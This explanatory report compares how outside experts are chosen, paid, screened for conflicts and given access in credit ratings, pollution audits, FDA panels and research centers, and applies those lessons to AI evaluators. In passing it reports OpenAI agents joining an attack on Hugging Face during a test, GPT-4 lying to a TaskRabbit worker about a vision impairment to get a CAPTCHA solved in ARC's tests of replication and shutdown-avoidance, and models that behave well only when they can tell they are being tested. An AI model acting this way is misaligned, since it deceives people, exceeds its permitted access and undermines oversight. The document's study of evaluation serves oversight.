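A board could drop agencies whose grades proved inaccurate, but it would take years to find out which ones those were. A bond may not mature for 20 years, and few bonds default in an ordinary year. Any measure that covered a shorter period would be easy to manipulate or would mostly reflect luck.

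### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat tried a similar reform where checking the expert was much easier. Since 1996 it had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

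There was good reason to distrust the existing audits. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for one, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, and left the rest to hire auditors as before. It had four parts:

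- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

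To check how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For particulates, a common form of air pollution, these auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

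Across all the pollutants compared, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. Because this compares each firm with itself, it is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered.

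About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. They were most at risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity or water, for serious violations.

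The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor with guaranteed pay could still have taken a bribe if nobody was checking. If plants had still chosen their auditors, an auditor could have kept profiting from a reputation for leniency despite the checks. Auditors paid less than the cost of the work would have had an incentive to invent readings, no matter who assigned them to the plant.

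The repeat measurements also answer Mandel's objection about effort, at least for pollution, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. Nobody can find out that quickly whether an A grade was right, so a board would have to judge whether the rating agency had followed a sensible method, which is a much weaker test.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national government included random selection in the audit rules it issued in August 2025, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* describes. Few findings about outside experts have influenced policy so directly, although a system that works for chimney emissions in Gujarat may not work elsewhere.

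### Experts who work for the government

FFRDCs avoid the problem because the sponsoring agency, rather than the industry, chooses the center and pays for its work. FFRDCs are also barred from competing for federal contracts, which protects private firms from a rival with privileged access to government information. But a center depends on its sponsor, so it may hesitate to report that one of the sponsor's favorite programs is failing.

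Government funding also doesn't guarantee independence when one part of the government regulates another. In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was preparing to judge whether the Department of Energy could safely bury highly radioactive waste. The national laboratories had much of the relevant expertise, but they worked for the department, which would be applying for the license. The commission therefore founded the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses in 1987 to have specialists who did not work for the applicant.

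The FDA also chooses its own advisers and pays them for their time on a committee, so a drug company cannot replace a skeptical panel with a friendlier one. Most of these advisers earn their living elsewhere, however, so paying them gives the FDA much less influence than a sponsor has over a center whose whole budget it controls.

### Who chose and paid AI evaluators in 2023

AI companies chose many of their own outside testers in 2023. OpenAI, for instance, recruited more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March. The White House commitments in July did not change this practice, so a company could keep choosing the testers it found most agreeable.

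Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that auditors needed to be chosen and paid independently. They noted that people may call a consultant a "third party" even when the consultant works for the company being examined. In one AI case, the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from an outside firm and controlled how the results were released, which led to conflicting accounts of the findings.

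The British Taskforce was closer to the FFRDC model. The government hired the researchers and selected the outside partners, so a developer could not dismiss a team for unwelcome findings. The American consortium, by contrast, allowed developers to join.

Philanthropy paid for much of the rest. ARC Evals, now METR, relied on donations and says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Donors normally have no product that would benefit from a good result. But they have opinions about which dangers matter, and an evaluator that relies on a few donors may study those dangers and neglect others. Donations can also stop, so they are an unreliable basis for permanent oversight.

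Companies can help an evaluator without paying it. METR has accepted free access to models and computing credits, which let an evaluator run a company's models without the usual charge. The evaluator cannot spend credits on salaries or save them for another purpose. But the credits determine how many tests it can afford, and the company can decline to provide more.

The sums have become large. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and METR investigated. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for the investigation. METR used a model from the same family as one of the attacking models for its analysis.

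The credits evidently did not make METR's report flattering to OpenAI, since it found that about 700 of the company's agents had joined the attack. It might also be reasonable to expect a company to pay for investigating its own accident. But OpenAI provided the credits voluntarily. If the next company refuses, an evaluator without a large budget may have to leave much of the evidence unexamined.

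Funding had not changed much by the start of 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a field funded by a mixture of philanthropy and company payments, with individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers take part voluntarily, so they have considerable influence over what evaluators examine and when. Evaluators who want to test a developer's next model may feel pressure to soften what they write about the current one.

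### Three proposals for AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to AI companies. The companies would pay fees into the system instead of hiring auditors themselves. The proposal is similar to what the Senate wanted for ratings and what the researchers set up in Gujarat.

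Assignment may work better for AI than for bonds, because a second team can often rerun an AI test within days. The clearinghouse could repeat a sample of each auditor's work and stop assigning companies to careless auditors. Repeating the work would help only if the tests were sound, since two teams can agree on a meaningless result.

The opt-in fees are the weak point, because a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and those that joined might have the least to hide. Congress could make membership compulsory or tie it to a benefit such as eligibility for government contracts. It would also have to protect the clearinghouse from political pressure, because an official who controlled the assignments could favor some auditors over others.

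Another approach lets developers keep hiring auditors but limits how much an auditor can depend on any one of them. The SEC already applies such a rule to registered rating agencies (NRSROs), which may not issue a rating for a client that provided 10% or more of their revenue in the previous year. An agency with thousands of clients can comply easily and could lose almost any of them without serious financial harm.

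An auditor of frontier AI would find it harder to meet a cap on income from any one client, because there are so few developers. If five companies were an auditor's only clients and paid equal amounts, each would provide 20% of its income. To get each share below 10%, the auditor would need to earn more than half its money elsewhere, perhaps from governments, donors or businesses that use AI. A cap also wouldn't stop a developer from asking several auditors how they would approach the job and hiring the most accommodating.

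Several legislative proposals have gone ahead without solving this problem. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private verifiers. A bill that California's legislature passed in August also relies on private verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but licensed firms would still compete for the developers' business.

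AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money on claims, so insurers would have a reason to hire demanding evaluators and charge careless developers more. Brundage and colleagues also see insurers as natural customers for audits, but they decline to recommend any one payment model because there is so little evidence about the alternatives.

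Insurance works best for harms that are fairly common and end in a successful claim. Insurers can use a long record of house fires to price fire coverage, but they have very little experience of the accidents that worry people most about frontier models. An insurer that sold $1 billion of coverage would also lose $1 billion whether the damage came to $1 billion or $50 billion, so it would have no financial reason to look carefully for the larger danger. And it would pay only for damage that somebody could trace to the developer and win compensation for, which excludes harms spread thinly across many people or that no court attributes to a particular model.

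## How conflicts of interest are screened

A government that chooses and pays its own experts can still end up with one who owns shares in the company under review. Agencies try to prevent this by asking experts about their interests before the experts start work. Among the older models, the FDA has the most detailed procedure. Its committees also vote in public, so researchers have been able to compare advisers' ties with their votes.

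### One adviser's path onto an FDA panel

Suppose the FDA asks a cardiologist to join a panel on a new heart drug. She owns $20,000 of shares in the company that makes it, and her university is running one of the company's trials. Two years ago a competitor paid her to give talks.

If she accepts, she becomes a special government employee and is subject to the main criminal conflict-of-interest law for federal officials, 18 U.S.C. 208. She may not take a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect her finances. The ban also covers the financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, her business partners, her employer, any organization she helps to run and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. A violation can lead to a year in prison, or five years if it is willful.

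Before the meeting, the adviser fills in a confidential form about her investments, jobs, consulting and grants. FDA staff compare her answers with a list of companies that the panel's advice could affect, including competitors, since a new drug may take some of their sales. Her talks ended too long ago to count. Her $20,000 of stock does count, because federal ethics rules let an adviser keep at most $15,000 of publicly traded stock in the affected companies. The university's trial contract also counts, because the university employs her.

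An expert whose shares and contract both create conflicts could sell the shares, but the contract would still be a problem. The FDA must then either keep her off the panel or give her a conflict-of-interest waiver. To grant a waiver to a committee member, the official who appoints her must certify in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict. In guidance from 2008, the FDA said it would generally exclude anyone whose conflicting interests totaled more than $50,000.

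To let an outside expert with a conflict of interest take part in a meeting, the FDA has to publish a waiver on its website, normally at least 15 days beforehand, with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. Without a waiver, the expert must recuse herself from the matter, but she can still serve at other meetings where she has no conflict.

A separate ethics rule covers the appearance of bias. The cardiologist might have left the company six months ago, or have a parent who works there. In either case she may have no financial interest, but the agency still has to consider whether a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. It can let her take part, and the rule on publishing waivers does not cover that decision.

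### How the rules tightened and loosened

The FDA used to grant waivers much more freely. In February 2005, a panel of 32 advisers voted on the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, which researchers had linked to heart attacks and strokes. The New York Times reported that ten of the advisers had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. The panel supported letting Vioxx back on the market by 17 votes to 15. Without those ten advisers' votes, it would have opposed this by 14 to 8, and the Bextra result would also have been reversed.

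Congress tightened the rules in 2007. The FDA could give a waiver only if the committee would otherwise lack essential expertise, and it had to cut its waiver rate by 5% a year for five years. In 2012 Congress dropped both requirements, after complaints that they made it hard to fill panels. The criminal law and the duty to publish waivers stayed in place.

In April 2025 the FDA said it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as committee members wherever the law allowed. The change was smaller than it sounds, because most of these employees were the committees' industry representatives, who had no vote and whose loyalties were obvious. The new policy did not address academics with consulting contracts, who do have a vote and whose interests are less visible.

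In 2025 the FDA also began holding "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. It did not run them as formal advisory committees, so the usual screening and publication of waivers did not apply. An agency can therefore avoid its own strict committee rules by consulting a group that is not a formal committee.

### What advisers' votes reveal

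Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, used agendas and transcripts from 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004 to find out who had disclosed a conflict and how each person voted. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict. About 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members recused themselves.

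Lurie and colleagues found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes. When they recounted the votes on particular products without the people who had conflicts, the margin usually became less favorable to the drug, but the majority never changed sides. The Vioxx meeting, held just after the four years they studied, does not contradict their count, but it shows that the lack of a changed outcome in those years did not prove that conflicts were harmless.

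*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found a clearer pattern by separating advisers with ties to one company from those with ties to several. It covered about 1,400 advisers from 1997 to 2011. Advisers whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with advisers who had no ties. Those who served on the maker's advisory board but no competitor's had almost five times the odds. If an adviser without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

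Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias. An older study that combined the two groups would have found a weak effect even if the effect in one group was strong. The result also suggests that limits on the total value of an adviser's interests may exclude the wrong people. A specialist who consults for six companies can easily exceed a dollar limit, but has less reason to favor any one of them.

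Neither study can show that money changed anyone's vote. A doctor who already thinks a company's drug is promising may be happy to join its advisory board, and the company is likely to invite doctors who think so. Such a doctor would probably have voted yes without being paid. Separating the two explanations would take something like randomly assigning consulting contracts, and nobody is going to run that experiment. But an agency that wants advisers who come to the evidence without a strong view doesn't necessarily need to know which explanation is right, because an exclusive tie is a warning sign either way.

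Payments can also come after the vote, when screening is over. For *Hidden Conflicts?* (2018), an investigation in the journal Science, Piller checked nearly four years of federal payment records for 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs it approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the drugs' makers or competitors. Of those, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven more than $1 million.

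Payments made after a vote are weaker evidence of bias than the amounts suggest. A later payment can affect a vote only if the adviser expected it, and companies would want to work with leading specialists regardless of how they had voted. Piller's figures include no comparison with similar specialists who never advised the FDA. They do show a gap in the law, which covers an adviser who is negotiating for a job but not one who merely hopes for an offer.

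### The case for experts with ties

The usual defense of waivers is that the best experts often have ties. Drug companies pay for most large trials of new drugs, so a physician who knows how such trials go wrong has often helped run one. A panel without these people might miss a serious flaw in the data. Pham-Kanter's results partly support this defense, since the advisers with several ties did not favor the company.

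Experts with conflicts of interest may have knowledge a panel needs, which is a good reason to hear them but a weaker reason to give them a vote. American heart specialists' associations have found a sensible compromise for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panelist with a relevant conflict can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. This works only if there are enough panelists without conflicts, which is a reasonable assumption in cardiology but not in every field.

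### Organizational conflicts and the F-22

FFRDC staff work for a contractor rather than the government, so the criminal law that covers FDA advisers does not normally apply to them. Federal purchasing rules instead require the center as a whole to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business or relationships that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. The center must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The ban on commercial clients removes most of these conflicts, but the people in charge can still have outside interests.

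Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, was president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the Defense Department. He also sat on the board of EDO, a company that made missile launchers for the F-22 fighter. In 2006 the institute studied whether the Air Force should buy F-22s under a multiyear contract, and concluded that this would save money. EDO stood to benefit from steady orders. After a watchdog group and the press publicized the connection, Blair left EDO's board and then the institute.

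The Defense Department's inspector general found that Blair had broken the institute's own conflict rules by not recusing himself, but that he had not influenced the study. If so, the analysis was sound, but the institute had still lost some of the credibility that made its analysis worth buying. The institute had no commercial stake in the F-22, so finding the conflict required checking its president's other jobs as well as its own contracts.

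### Screening in the 2023 AI arrangements

People appointed to the Frontier AI Taskforce had to follow their department's conflict policy and, after they left, the government's business appointment rules. For up to two years, those rules can require former officials to get permission before they take certain jobs. Because the rules apply after the public work ends, they cover some of the kinds of payment that Piller found among FDA advisers.

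The Taskforce announced no similar rule for its partner organizations. Their contracts may have included conflict terms, but outsiders could not tell what a partner had to declare or whether anyone had to recuse themselves. Partners' researchers might not have gone through the conflict checks that researchers in government posts did, even when their work was similar.

Paul Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while leading the parent organization of ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners. The Taskforce published both facts in the same report but did not say whether he helped choose ARC Evals or stayed out of decisions about it. An FDA adviser in the same position would have needed a published waiver to take part in a decision that affected the organization's finances. Christiano may well have stayed out, and ARC Evals was an obvious choice because few groups had tested frontier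 models.

The American consortium did less screening. NIST asked applicants what they could contribute, but not about their funding, investments or clients. The law on cooperative research agreements requires agencies to have conflict-of-interest rules for their own employees, but not for the companies and universities that sign the agreements.

Consortium members such as OpenAI could be compared to the industry representatives on FDA panels. OpenAI's interest in how NIST tests its models is obvious without a disclosure form. The same reasoning does not work for a university laboratory or a small nonprofit, because other members might treat its views as neutral without knowing that a developer paid for its research.

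### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have since written their own rules. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), eight groups, including METR, RAND and the nonprofit evaluator Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. On December 4, 2025, the forum published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

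*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a test of whether a particular evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about its methods. Conflict rules are only one part of it. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict policy, and disclose potential conflicts with each evaluation.

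Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Few organizations publish anything so specific about themselves. However, the figures count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. They would leave out an early Anthropic investor who never worked there, even one who owned far more of the company than the employee donors.

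Apollo Research, another evaluator, had adopted a recusal rule before AEF-1 came out. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also bars Apollo from accepting payment that depends on the result, and any grants or investments from organizations it evaluates that fall outside its contracts with them.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules are far too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced money and staff moving between AI companies, charities and the forum's members, which by then numbered twelve. People involved in the forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. On December 3, 2026, Bak-Coleman listed the standard's loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

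The most serious loophole concerns past and future ties. Evaluators must disclose whether anyone on the team works for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but the checklist has no specific question about a job that ended last month, a recent consulting contract or an offer for a job next month. Scientific journals routinely require authors to disclose past ties, and one leading journal requires disclosure going back four years.

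Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and was credited on a report that evaluated OpenAI, among other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job.

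Federal rules for an FDA adviser are stricter on several of these points:

| Tie to the company | FDA adviser | AEF-1 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Works there now | Barred without a waiver | Must disclose |
| Is negotiating for a job there | Barred without a waiver | No specific question |
| Left within the past year | Agency checks for an appearance of bias | No specific question |
| Spouse owns shares | Barred above a small limit without a waiver | Must disclose |

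The criticism is somewhat unfair to METR in the first example, because Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an evaluator could reasonably read as covering job talks. The standard therefore did not prevent an honest evaluator from disclosing them, but a less honest one could fill in the checklist truthfully and leave them out. Disclosure is also much weaker than recusal, and someone hoping to join Anthropic should probably not assess it at all.

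AEF-1 also leaves a gap over competitors, because it forbids control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly forbid control by that company's rivals. An evaluator would, however, have to disclose a rival's shareholding. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI company, as one of its embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company with unusually close access. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. It may no longer hold the stake, and there is no evidence that it controls Goodfire. But an FDA panelist with a large enough holding in a competing drug company would have to sell the shares, get a waiver or withdraw.

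Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard does not address an evaluator's hope of being invited back, or require evaluators to find out whether their donors own stakes in AI companies. The hope of being invited back is hard to fix with any conflict rule, because the company controls the invitation. Requiring evaluators to check their donors' stakes would be fairly easy, at least for the largest donors.

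These gaps matter more as companies bring evaluators inside. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calling for embedded evaluators that frontier companies do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. Anthropic agreed in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic is setting them for its own evaluators, whereas at the FDA a drug company has no say in whether an adviser's conflict is acceptable.

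### Friends, spouses and effective altruism

Some of the most disputed ties do not involve money from a company. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, one of its lead investigators was married to Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports METR's response that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing is relevant, but federal ethics rules also cover a spouse who is still seeking such a position, so an agency would want to know when discussions about the board seat began.

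METR has disclosed its social ties in general terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes its statement that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant this close to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

METR's test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. This is close to the federal rule on appearances, but an FDA official applies that rule to somebody else, while METR applies its test to its own staff. Recusal also works poorly when ties are so widespread, because an evaluator can take one person off a project over a spouse's job but can't replace everyone who has friends at Anthropic.

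Critics also object to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its supporters consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading companies, and some critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to the movement.

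These objections concern different biases. An evaluator with friends at a company might be too lenient with it, while an evaluator who expects AI to cause a disaster might exaggerate what a test shows. Bak-Coleman connects the two by pointing out that some of the wealthy donors behind these charities have also invested in AI companies. Such a donor may profit from a company's success and also sincerely fear what it is building. It is not clear which way that would influence an evaluator, if at all.

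A map of connections can't show whether ties affect evaluators' judgments. The FDA studies compared the votes of advisers with and without ties, but nobody can do the same for AI evaluators because they usually publish joint reports. The companies and some safety researchers answer that the field has always been small and that former company employees are well placed to judge what models can do. Drug advisers make the same defense, and it is probably stronger for AI evaluators because fewer people could replace them. But it supports using these people with better disclosure and recusal rather than keeping the current rules.

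Conflict rules are also poorly suited to beliefs. An adviser cannot give up an opinion about whether AI is dangerous the way they can sell shares. An agency that excluded people for such opinions could easily end up with a panel that held the opposite view. Advisory committee law instead deals with opinions by requiring a balanced membership.

### The director who was replaced in April 2026

Without a clear procedure, a government can handle an expert's past industry ties badly, as the US did in 2026. That April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going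 through onboarding at the time.

The department would say only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Many people would suspect that the reason was Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration after refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. If so, the decision differed from ordinary conflict screening, which is meant to stop officials from favoring a former employer. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic would have been a reason to reject Burns however impartial Burns was.

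Burns had a conflict of interest. Under ordinary federal rules, Burns could have sold any Anthropic shares and would normally have stayed out of matters involving the company for a year after leaving it. But the center tests models from only a handful of leading developers, so a director who had to stay out of Anthropic matters would have missed a large part of the job.

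## How the expert gets access to what it judges

Experts with no conflicts of interest can still reach the wrong conclusion if they see the wrong evidence. Some get a company's data through a government agency that can demand it. Others see only what the company agrees to show them, and AI evaluators have nearly always been in that position.

### The bargain behind a research center's access

Suppose the FAA is paying a company to write new air traffic control software, and the software keeps failing. To find out why, an outside engineer would need the source code, the company's test records and frank conversations with the officials running the project. The company would be reluctant to show its code and records to an ordinary consulting firm, which might bid against it for the next contract.

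A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) gets access by agreeing not to compete for other federal contracts. Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets the terms. The agency and the center first sign an agreement that states the center's mission and includes this ban. The agency can then give the center access to its records, staff and buildings, and to confidential data from the agency's suppliers. In return, the center must work objectively and in the public interest.

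The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that a new section, 35.402, keeps the bargain almost unchanged. The new text is slightly firmer, saying that centers "must not" use their privileged access to compete with private firms, whereas the old text said only that this was not the government's intent. Agencies could adopt the new wording before the formal rulemaking was finished.

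The ban on competing does not cover the center's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. The rule also allows an industrial firm to run a center. An agency that chose such a firm would have to make sure that the center did not share suppliers' secrets with the rest of the firm.

A more important limit, at least for AI, is that the center gets its access through the agency. The rule gives it no right of access to a company that sells nothing to the government. Even data from the government's suppliers can be slow to arrive. A 2020 report by Congress's audit office describes a Defense Department pilot program meant to let researchers use the data they needed without getting permission from each company that owned it.

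### How airlines share flight data with MITRE

The FAA wanted safety data that belonged to the airlines it regulates, so it needed a different kind of agreement. In 2007 it and the industry started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which MITRE operates. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and voluntary reports from pilots and other staff about mistakes and near misses. MITRE combines these with other information, such as radar tracks and weather records.

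An airline has reason to keep such records to itself because they could embarrass it, help a plaintiff's lawyer or lead to a fine. The program therefore limits how they can be used. MITRE removes identifying details and gives the FAA combined results that do not name airlines. Under a separate federal rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved flight-recorder program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A board of government and industry members decides what the program will study.

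Pooling the data mainly helps MITRE see patterns too rare for one airline to notice. If each of 40 airlines gets two false warnings a year on the same approach, none of them is likely to investigate, but the combined data contain 80. In one early study, warnings that aircraft were too close to the ground clustered over hills near San Francisco Bay, and the FAA changed its procedures there. Each airline can also compare its own record with the industry's.

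Combining the data also hides differences between airlines from the regulator. Suppose that 40 airlines each make the same number of landings at an airport. At 39 of them, two approaches in every thousand are dangerously fast or high, but at the other one, 20 are. The combined rate is 2.45 per thousand, which looks unremarkable. The bad airline can see that it is far above the average and may fix the problem, but the FAA cannot tell from this figure that such an airline exists.

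The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that FAA inspectors, who visit individual airlines, had limited access to the program's information. Their access is limited largely because airlines would share much less if inspectors could trace every mistake to its source. The arrangement is tolerable because the FAA can also inspect an airline's aircraft, demand its records and ground its fleet.

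Having data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. An airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed existing records for the airport and found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within about a nautical mile of each other while less than 400 feet apart vertically.

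### What a drug company has to hand over

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send the FDA full reports of its studies. The agency usually gets data on individual patients too, so its statisticians can rerun the company's analysis instead of trusting the summary. It can also send inspectors to the hospitals that ran the trials. If something important is missing, the FDA can refuse to consider the application, and the company loses money every month it waits.

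The advisory committee sees much less than this. Its members receive a briefing package with the company's account of the evidence and the FDA staff's analysis. They can ask questions at the meeting, but they do not normally work through the raw data and have no power to demand more, so they depend on the agency's staff to find the weak points.

Even so, this access can be far better than what independent experts get elsewhere. In 2000 a leading medical journal published a trial in which the painkiller Celebrex appeared to cause fewer ulcers than older drugs. The gastroenterologist Michael Wolfe co-wrote a favorable editorial about it. Wolfe later sat on the FDA panel that reviewed the same research and discovered that the article had reported only the first six months of a longer trial. In the full data, most of the advantage disappeared. Wolfe was furious, and told the Washington Post that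 the article had been the only data available when he co-wrote the editorial. The panel had the full data because a law had forced the company to give the FDA everything.

### Equal access for rival rating agencies

Credit rating agencies relied mostly on information from issuers. When they rated mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, they did not routinely verify the borrowers' reported incomes or the reported values of the houses. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2008 that no rule required them to.

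The SEC tried to widen access with an addition to its Rule 17g-5 that took effect in 2010. It applies to structured products such as packages of mortgages, whose issuers could otherwise withhold information from rival rating agencies. The bank arranging the deal must post on a password-protected website everything it gives the agency it has hired. Any other registered agency can then use that information to publish its own rating. The SEC hoped that a hired agency would be less generous if a competitor could expose an inflated rating.

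To get access, a rival agency must promise to keep the material confidential and use it only for ratings. If it looks at ten or more deals in a year, it must rate at least 10% of them, so an agency that looked at 50 deals would have to issue at least five ratings that nobody had paid for.

Agencies published very few ratings this way, though some used what they knew of a deal to write critical commentary. A likely reason is that analyzing a complicated security takes skilled people a long time, and the rule gave rivals the data but no income. Rivals might also have worried about annoying banks that could hire them next time. Equal access also did not make the information more accurate, since every agency that logged in would see the same mistaken house prices.

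### What ARC could test in GPT-4

ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, to find out whether the model could survive on its own by getting money, copying itself to new computers and avoiding shutdown. The team let the model write and run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. It then set tasks such as tricking a particular person into giving up a password, or setting up another language model on a new server.

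In the best-known test, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. With a researcher's help, it contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. But the model did badly on many of the other steps, and ARC concluded that the versions it tested could not replicate and gather resources effectively.

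ARC's findings apply only to the versions it tested. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the testing that ARC did not have the final model, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the abilities ARC was looking for. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks being tested. Someone who stole the model could do that, so a test without fine-tuning may underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

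ARC mostly had black-box access, meaning that it could send a model inputs and look at the outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access. With it, they might fine-tune the model, examine its internal activity or read how the company trained it. This would help them detect a model that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested, a possibility that good answers alone cannot rule out.

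OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone test GPT-4, and the public learned more from ARC's limited test than it would have from no test. But in a drug application, the FDA would not accept trials of an earlier formula as proof that the final one was safe, at least without evidence that the two behaved alike.

### Promised and delivered access after Bletchley

UK AISI's *Third progress report*, published three months after the Bletchley summit, listed the start of the promised testing among the institute's achievements. But Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading company that had given the institute access to a model before its release. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

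Clark had a point, because the companies and the government had not settled what "access" meant, how long testers would have, or what would happen if they found something alarming in the last week. A company might also be willing to let a government query its model but not to hand over the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and what a thief would most want.

Access improved later in 2024. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and in August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested models from both companies. The promise made at Bletchley was therefore partly kept, although this took most of a year and no law required it.

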